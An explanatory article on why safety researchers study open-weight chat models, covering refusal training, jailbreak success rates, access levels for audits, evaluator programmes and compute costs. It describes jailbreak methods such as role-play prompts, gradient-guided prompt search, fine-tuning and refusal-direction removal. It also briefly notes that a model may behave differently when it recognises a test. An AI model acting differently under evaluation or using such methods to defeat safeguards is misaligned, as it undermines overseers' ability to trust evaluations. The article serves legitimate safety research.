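# Open-weight chat models as subjects for interpretability and jailbreak research

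## What is an open-weight chat model, and why do safety researchers use one?

An open-weight chat model is a language model that answers requests in conversation and that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of such models. Their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, along with the tokenizer and the code that runs the model. Much of the research on why language models refuse harmful requests, and on how those refusals fail, uses these models because researchers can inspect and change their internal computations and rerun the same experiment years later.

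### How a chat model answers a request

Suppose a user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model that Meta released in July 2024, how to get red wine out of wool. The software first puts the question into a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its answer from there.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. The model looks up each number in a table of embeddings and gets a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one performs the same kind of update:

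*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

Attention brings in information from earlier positions (that the stain is wine, say, when the model is processing "wool"). The feed-forward part does further computation at a single position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another large table and gets one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

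*p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)*

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice of token is. At low values, the software nearly always picks the top-scoring token. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. Always picking the top token would make answers more repeatable, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that few people run models that way today, even open ones.

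The same loop produces refusals. Given a harmful request, a safety-trained model puts most of its probability on an opening such as "I can't", and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Because the opening is usually sampled at random, the model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its activations, the vectors it computes at a given layer and token position, differ with every input. In the seven models that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers, these vectors hold between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output quantity, such as the probability of "I can't", changes as each input, activation or weight changes. Training uses gradients to determine how to adjust the weights, and an attacker can use them to determine how to adjust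 the prompt.

### How training produces refusal

A base model is trained on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it is given and does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. Post-training, which consists of instruction and safety training, turns a base model into a chat model.

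Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published every stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days of base training and about nine of post-training. Post-training had three steps:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to imitate example replies, refusals among them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the counts for Olmo 3's chat data. They include 49,965 examples from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and 10,957 from CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should decline. Ordinary conversations from one collection alone number 302,406.
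- **Direct preference optimisation** works on pairs of replies to one prompt, and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the researchers sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself. Where the model had both refused and complied, the refusal became the preferred reply and the unsafe answer the rejected one.
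- **Reinforcement learning** rewards replies that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Developers often publish the base model alongside the chat model, which lets researchers look for what post-training changed. The interpretability experiments in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for instance, use both versions of several Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. This comparison has become harder. Ai2 deliberately mixed instruction data into a late stage of Olmo 3's base training, which makes the base and chat models less distinct, and no base model is available for Qwen 3 32B.

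### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it learned to refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which is the fraction of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful response. A person, a rule or another model judges which responses count as harmful.

Ettinger and colleagues ran such tests on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model after each step of post-training. On HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests that they used without any jailbreak, the rate fell from 12.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 5.1% in the finished model. On 300 prompts that wrap similar requests in a role-play with no rules, it rose from 10.0% to 24.8%. Meanwhile the model became less prone to needless refusal: it turned down 11.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests at first,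 and 2.0% at the end. The finished model is therefore more useful and firmer against plain requests, yet this role-play works on it more than twice as often. (The HarmBench and role-play figures do not compare directly with each other. The judge looked for unsafe content in HarmBench responses, and for a mere failure to refuse in the role-play test.)

### API-only, open-weight and fully open models

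Anthropic's Claude is an API-only model, which means that Anthropic runs it on servers it controls and users see its output through an app or a programming interface (API). GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, is open-weight. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is fully open because Ai2 also publishes its training data and code. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, as updated in December 2025, describes it as the institute's most capable fully open chat model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents a newer fully open release that contains only base models.

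*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum and gives NVIDIA's Nemotron models as the prime example, because NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of their training data. The weights are enough for most experiments on refusal. Researchers also need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from, which is why Michaelov and colleagues judge open weights only "sometimes" sufficient for research on a model's internal mechanisms.

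### Why researchers run the model themselves

The most obvious reason to use an open-weight model is access to its internals. A researcher who has the weights can record any activation, compute any gradient, delete or add a component, and see whether the model still refuses. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* needed open-weight models because it studied internal representations. Some jailbreak studies, however, need only the model's outputs.

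A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas providers update and retire the models they host. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that a third of the computational linguistics papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that the provider had since shut down. With a stored copy of the weights, another laboratory can repeat the work. Its outputs may still differ if its hardware and software differ, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report both.

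A commercial chat service may add a hidden system prompt, filter its outputs or call other software, so an outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which part of the system produced it. Researchers who run a model on their own machine control what surrounds it. They can also submit the hundreds of harmful requests that a jailbreak study requires without a provider closing their account. Some legal limits remain, since the licences of Llama and several other model families include acceptable-use policies, though Lambert observes that many such licence terms have never come before a court.

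Open models are not the better choice for every study. They take more work to set up than a commercial API, and findings about them may not apply to the most capable models, which are available only through an API.

### What published research does with the weights

The best evidence on how researchers use this access is *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for well-cited papers that named one of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 papers and kept 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models, then drew up a list of eight uses from both sets.

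| Use | What the researcher does | Are weights necessary? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further for a task or domain | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analyses weights, activations or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinks the model or lowers its numerical precision | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Alters the model in some other way, such as editing layers | Yes | 16% |
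| Continued pretraining | Extends general knowledge with large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merges models or joins text to images | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how models run on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies outputs | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used several of these methods. Methods varied little for closed models. All 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and Miller and colleagues found the only eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model by searching for them specifically.

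Two of the safety papers in the sample show when research needs open weights and when a commercial API is enough. Researchers in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safety, then edited them to strengthen the models against jailbreaks. No commercial API let them examine or modify layers in the way they needed. Another team used OpenAI's API to show that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of adversarial examples weakened its refusals. The API was enough because their data fit under OpenAI's size limit and they only needed to see how the outputs changed.

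So the "mostly" in the table depends on what companies choose to offer. During the project, OpenAI halved the amount of fine-tuning data it accepted, from 1 GB to 512 MB, and added new training methods. A provider could in principle give outsiders far more access, though Miller and colleagues see commercial reasons not to.

Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 67% for fine-tuning is a share of weight-dependent papers, not of all papers on open models. Their search missed papers that name the model only in the body text, and it could not cover unpublished work inside companies. The open model families date from April 2024 or earlier, and none came with its pretraining data. The study is good evidence that having the weights makes more kinds of experiment possible, but it does not measure how much safety research has gained from them.

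### Which models became the standard subjects

Two models from 2023 dominated early jailbreak research. Vicuna appeared in March, when a group of university researchers fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July, after extensive safety training. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, Llama 2-Chat was hard, and both fitted on hardware that a university could afford. An influential gradient-based attack published that July used both, and later benchmarks kept them, which made new results comparable with old ones. Model choices have since shifted. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that among scientific papers from the first half of 2026 that used more than one model family, 62.1% used Qwen, 41.3% used Llama (down from 58.7% in 2024), 26.2% used DeepSeek and 14.6% used Gemma. These figures cover all of science,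 so they are only a rough guide to safety research. Small models remain the norm. The median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues audited had 8 billion parameters. The newsletter Interconnects has noted a drawback of concentrating on one family, which is that results from experiments on Qwen may not reproduce on other models.

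## What access does each kind of experiment need?

Researchers sort access to a model into levels, using terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets a researcher choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the researcher read and change the weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how a developer built and runs the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. A fully open model also comes with much of the outside-the-box information.

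The borders between the levels are loose. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A provider can run the training on its own servers without releasing the weights. Asking which quantity an experiment uses is more useful. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists forms of access this way, and the table builds on that list.

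| Experiment | Quantity needed | Minimum access | Why outputs cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | The text of many replies | Black-box | They can: the replies are what the researcher measures |
| Scoring with token probabilities | Logits or probabilities of chosen tokens | Grey-box | A rare reply may not turn up in thousands of samples |
| Gradient-guided prompt search | Gradient of a target output with respect to the input | White-box | A reply shows that a prompt failed, not which change would help |
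| Reading activations with a probe | Activations at chosen layers and positions | Grey-box | A model can register something that never shows in its reply |
| Changing activations | Write access to activations during a run | White-box | A new prompt changes many activations at once, so it cannot isolate one |
| Fine-tuning | Weight updates from chosen examples | Grey-box if the provider runs it, otherwise white-box | Prompts leave the weights alone, so replies do not show what further training would bring out |
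| Editing weights | Read and write access to individual weights | White-box | Replies do not show which weights produced them |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | The training examples, ideally with saved versions of the model from during training | Full openness | Different training data can lead to the same reply |

Token probabilities matter most for rare replies. The probability that a model answers prompt *x* with one exact reply *y* is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

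*log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))*

With access to the weights, a researcher can get the probability of every token in a given reply from one pass through the model, and multiply them to get the probability of the whole reply. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a researcher who can only sample needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. An API that returns probabilities for only the top few tokens may leave out an unlikely token in the reply. Jailbreak studies still sample answers and judge them, because the calculation covers only one wording and a model can comply with a harmful request in countless others.

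Gradients save work in a similar way. A 20-token prompt for Llama 3.1 has about 2.6 million possible one-token changes (20 positions times 128,255 other tokens). One backward pass gives a rough estimate of how each change would affect the target output, so a researcher can try the most promising ones. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a much larger change. Without gradients, as Casper and colleagues note, an attacker has to approximate them from many queries, or develop the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers.

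A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value, and patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Bucknall and Trager point out that neither probing nor ablation requires the researcher to see the numbers themselves, so a provider could in principle run both on request.

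### One refusal at four levels of access

Suppose a chat model refuses to answer "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" The request is harmless, and a researcher wants to know why the model turned it down. (The figures here are invented for illustration.)

With black-box access, the researcher asks the question 100 times and counts 40 refusals. Replacing "kill" with "close" reduces the count to 2. This shows that the word affects refusals, which is enough for someone who only wants to know how the service treats its users. But a filter or a hidden system prompt might be causing the refusals, and asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable way to find out. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to be faithful to their actual reasoning.

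With grey-box access, a researcher can tell whether the filter caused the refusal, provided that the company shows the filter's verdict, which Charnock and colleagues include at this level. Suppose the filter let the request through. The token probabilities then show that the model gives "I can't" a probability of 0.38 as its opening. They also reveal effects too small to see in 100 answers. For example, adding "on my laptop" might lower the probability to 0.31. If the company also shares activations, the researcher can use a probe to test whether the model represents the request as harmful. The researcher then has a plausible explanation, that the model mistakes the request for a violent one, but the evidence for it is still a correlation.

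With white-box access, a researcher can test that explanation by recording the activations from the "close" version and patching them into the "kill" version, one layer and position at a time. If the refusal disappears only when the patch covers the word "kill" in a few middle layers, the computation there is a cause of the refusal, at least for this prompt. The researcher could also remove the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal makes a model refuse less, and see whether the model answers.

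To learn how the model came to treat the word that way, the researcher also needs the training data. With Olmo 3, they could search Ai2's published examples for refusals of requests that contain "kill". They could also put the question to the versions saved after each step of post-training to see when the refusal first appears. A match in the data would only suggest that those examples caused the refusal. To show that they did, the researcher has to retrain the model without them and check whether it now answers, which requires the original data and code as well as the weights.

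### Can an audit rely on outputs alone?

Audits are structured evaluations that look for risks in an AI system. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked mainly with black-box access. Casper and colleagues object that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none does. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so auditors test the ones they happen to think of. A developer who knows the tests can then correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

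White-box methods let researchers search for a wider range of failures. Gradient-based attacks find prompts that look like gibberish and that a person would be unlikely to try. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can restore harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits are therefore better at finding problems, even in a system that the public will only use as a black box.

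Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, illustrates the value of access to internals. An auditor who has only outputs can compare the replies to self-described conservatives and liberals, and argue from examples. An auditor who has the activations can also train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't pandering to users' politics, because it suggests that the model holds no information about them, though the classifiers may simply be too weak. The test may seldom give this result, because a competent model tends to keep track of what its user has just told it.

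Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box tests. They compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model determines behaviour, because the same data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on details such as the initial weights. When an auditor queries the system that users will get, the results are evidence about that system. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also reveal little about trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the architecture. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have.

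This conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than it appears to. Cen and Alur argue partly for any access to the finished model over access to what went into it, and a researcher with the weights also has access to the finished model. They also grant that black-box tests don't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that auditors will often need to add token probabilities or experiments on related open models. The remaining disagreement is over how much more access to give by default. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever an audit calls for high scrutiny. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

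The access needed for jailbreak research depends on the research question. Testing whether an attack currently works on a commercial chat service requires access to the deployed system with its filters in place, and experiments on downloaded weights cannot substitute for this. To study why a model's refusal failed, researchers need access to its internals.

Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that the model behind an API can change without notice, which can make an audit out of date. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's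 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The least access that will do

A company can give outside researchers more access than a chat window without publishing its model's weights. Bucknall and Trager ask what "minimally sufficient access" would be, meaning the least access researchers need for a given kind of work. To find out, they classified 66 AI safety papers collected in April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers.

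Evaluations often needed only limited access. Of the 15 evaluation papers, five used only an API and three combined an API with other kinds of access or otherwise mixed their sources. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their organisations had built, nine used open models, and two used a mixture. One interviewee said that interpretability work currently needs "everything". These counts probably overstate how many researchers can study in-house models, because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

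Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly affected which projects they took on. Missing information about a model can also undermine a finished result. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably never had such training.

They recommend that providers build research APIs that offer logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable model versions, and related models of different sizes and stages of training. They also recommend that providers disclose more about how they made each model and keep the most sensitive access for researchers they trust. Such an API would support the sampling, scoring and fine-tuning experiments in the table, but probing, patching and gradient-guided search would need more access.

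Casper and colleagues propose a way to supply the rest, which they call "de facto white-box" access. An auditor could run any computation on the model's internals through an API, but could not copy the weights. In one version, auditors develop their code on a mock model, and the company then runs it on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design because some combinations of internal quantities would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. For audits that need unrestricted access, Casper and colleagues suggest hosting the auditors at the company's offices.

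### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The Code does not specify what that means in practice, but it names three standards that a company might meet. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. Their levels are for testing dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, but refusal research uses the same kinds of access.

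| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, read its raw reasoning, switch filters on and off, and test versions from during training and a version without refusal training | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see token probabilities and filter verdicts, change the sampling method, and fine-tune on any data | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
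| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change activations, compute gradients, fine-tune towards an objective of their own, and examine the filters directly | More than 20 business days | More innovative processes |

The company discloses more at each level. At AL1, evaluators receive the system prompt and an outline of sensitive topics in the training data, and at AL3 they receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the datasets.

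Even AL1, the lowest level, gives evaluators much more than a paying customer gets, including a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Comparing it with the released model lets them tell whether a poor answer reflects refusal or a lack of knowledge. AL3, the highest level, does not include a copy of the weights, so evaluators would still depend on the company to repeat an experiment later.

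The match between levels and standards is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation of the Code. They expect it to change as practice changes, and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today because its security risks are modest and existing safeguards can handle most of them.

### What outside evaluators of API-only models receive

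Until late 2026, outside evaluations mostly stayed near the bottom of this scale. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, while the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it rarely leaves time to design a new test or rerun one that broke.

OpenAI gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes similar access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave government testers in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the safeguards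 worked. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any company had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access covering training, evaluation and deployment. The research organisation GovAI argued for embedding evaluators in AI companies the same month. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that earlier evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final checkpoint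 shortly before release is too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were beginning to work with access close to that of Anthropic's own staff. METR will publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work with OpenAI.

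OpenAI gives outside evaluators access on quite different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December 2026, in which its staff can query a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records.

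Goodfire's project comes closest to the white-box rows of the table. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Charnock and colleagues had found no access that deep ten months earlier. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

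Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

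The agreements also limit what other researchers will learn. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. Transluce can say publicly which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Another laboratory would need its own agreement with OpenAI to repeat the work, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can rerun a patching experiment on Llama or Olmo.

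## Which open model should a study use, and what does it cost to run?

A good model for a refusal study refuses harmful requests when nobody is attacking it, fits on hardware the researcher can get, and has a published base model for comparison. It also helps if interpretability tools already exist for it, its training data are public, its licence allows the planned work, and earlier papers used it. No current model is best on every count, so researchers have to decide which criteria their question depends on.

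### Refusal without an attack

Researchers studying jailbreaks need to know how often a model complies with plain harmful requests. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, measured this baseline for six small chat models in October 2026. They sent each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a widely used test set, 20 times each, with an empty system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers manually checked every reply it marked unsafe. They counted a model as complying with a request if any of its 20 replies was unsafe.

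| Chat model | Requests with at least one unsafe reply, no attack |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% |

On this measure, an attack could raise the score by at most one point on Mistral-7B and 92 points on Llama-3.1-8B. A paper that reported only the score under attack could make a useless method look nearly perfect on Mistral-7B. Model size is a poor guide to refusal, since the smallest model here has the second-lowest rate.

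Mistral-7B's 99% is the share of requests that got at least one unsafe reply in 20, so the model may comply less than 99% of the time. If a model complied with each request 4% of the time, 56% of requests (1 − 0.96²⁰) would get at least one unsafe reply, the same as GLM-4-9B's score. Real requests differ in how often they succeed, so we can't work out the rate for single replies from these figures.

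Interpretability studies also need a model that refuses. If a model answers nearly everything, a researcher who wants to compare its activations when it refuses and when it complies will have few refusals to record.

### Memory for the weights

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the number of bytes of memory needed for the weights is twice the number of parameters.

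| Parameters | Running at 16 bits | Running at 4 bits | Fine-tuning every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1.1 TB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 6.5 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 16 TB |

An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one good gaming card with 24 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, and a trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 of them. Dubey and colleagues ran all six of their models on a single 80 GB GPU through Google Colab, a cloud service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a 530-billion-parameter model as 1 TB. Researchers have to split a model that large across several machines and make their experiment code work with the split.

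Some large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

The conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate attention results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.1 8B, these results take up 131 kB per token, so running 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens at once adds 13 GB.

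**Gradients** add to this because the software must store results from every layer and then work backwards through them. When an attacker needs only the gradient with respect to the prompt, the weights stay fixed and the computation roughly doubles. The extra memory depends on how many tokens the GPU processes at once.

**Fine-tuning** every weight needs far more memory. In a common set-up with Adam, the usual optimiser, each parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. The last column of the table uses this figure and leaves out activations.

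Many researchers avoid most of the memory use of full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A typical set-up for Llama 3.1 8B trains 42 million parameters, about 0.5% of the model's total, which need 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, so if it fails to remove a behaviour, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

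**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 35 GB and fits on one GPU. But four bits can represent only 16 values. If a block of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08, evenly spaced values are about 0.011 apart, and rounding can move a weight by about 0.005. Across billions of weights, these shifts change the activations and may make the model comply with a borderline request it would otherwise refuse. Because a quantized model is a slightly different subject, researchers who use one should measure its baseline separately and repeat their main result at 16 bits if they can. The four-bit weights are also hard to train, because a typical update is smaller than the gap between two values, so researchers usually freeze them and train added LoRA matrices at higher precision.

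### Storage for activations

Saving activations can take more space than saving the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, saving the residual stream after all 32 layers, at two bytes per number, takes:

*32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes per token*

Saving the activations from all 32 layers takes 262 GB for a million tokens, but most refusal experiments need only a tiny part of that. To look for a refusal direction with 500 prompts, a researcher can save the activations at just the last position of each prompt, which takes 131 MB.

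Storage gets expensive when a study trains new interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A single layer's activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 TB after compression. Goodfire modified an inference server, which is software for running models quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could do the job in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive approach, it would take 347 days.

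### Running an experiment on someone else's GPUs

Most university groups cannot host a 405-billion-parameter model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change the models' internals remotely. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library that also works on their own machines.

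Suppose a researcher wants to raise the activity of three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, an example that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use. With the prompt "The truth is the", the change makes the model continue with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that names the layer and the neurons, sets their new values and marks which results to keep. PyTorch is the standard library for neural networks.
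2. NNsight does not run the code yet. It records the steps as an "intervention graph", a list of operations with the points where each one reads from the model or writes to it.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. If the model is spread over many GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights.
4. NDIF runs the prompt, makes the changes at the marked points and returns only the results that the researcher asked for.

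Each intervention applies to a single request and does not change the stored weights, so many people can share one copy of the model. Large activations also stay on the server unless someone asks for them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found that activation patching ran faster through NDIF than on their own computing node for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. Loading time also almost disappeared. For a small model, the delay of sending the request outweighs the gain, and any common local library will do. Four of these libraries each took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B.

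NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing an experiment on a small local model, then running the same code remotely on a large one. NDIF's remote service is free for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the service's models. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also featured OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and offered to load other models and training checkpoints on demand. Users need the model provider's permission where a licence requires it.

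Researchers studying refusal have to check which version of a model they are getting. The example with the three neurons uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no refusal training. Hosted services can also disappear. Goodfire once offered an interface for exploring and steering Llama 3.3 70B, but it deprecated the demo and the API in February 2026, according to a notice on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

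### Gemma Scope 2

Using ready-made tools can save a researcher more money than choosing a smaller model. The largest set that covers both base and chat models is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It consists mainly of sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite the whole activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. One of the directions that Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. If *x* is the activation, the SAE computes:

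*f = σ(W₁x + b₁)*

*x̂ = W₂f + b₂*

The list *f* holds the strength of every direction in the dictionary, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The function *σ* sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training rewards a close match between *x̂* and *x* and penalises the number of non-zero strengths. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use roughly 10 to 150 directions at a time, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million.

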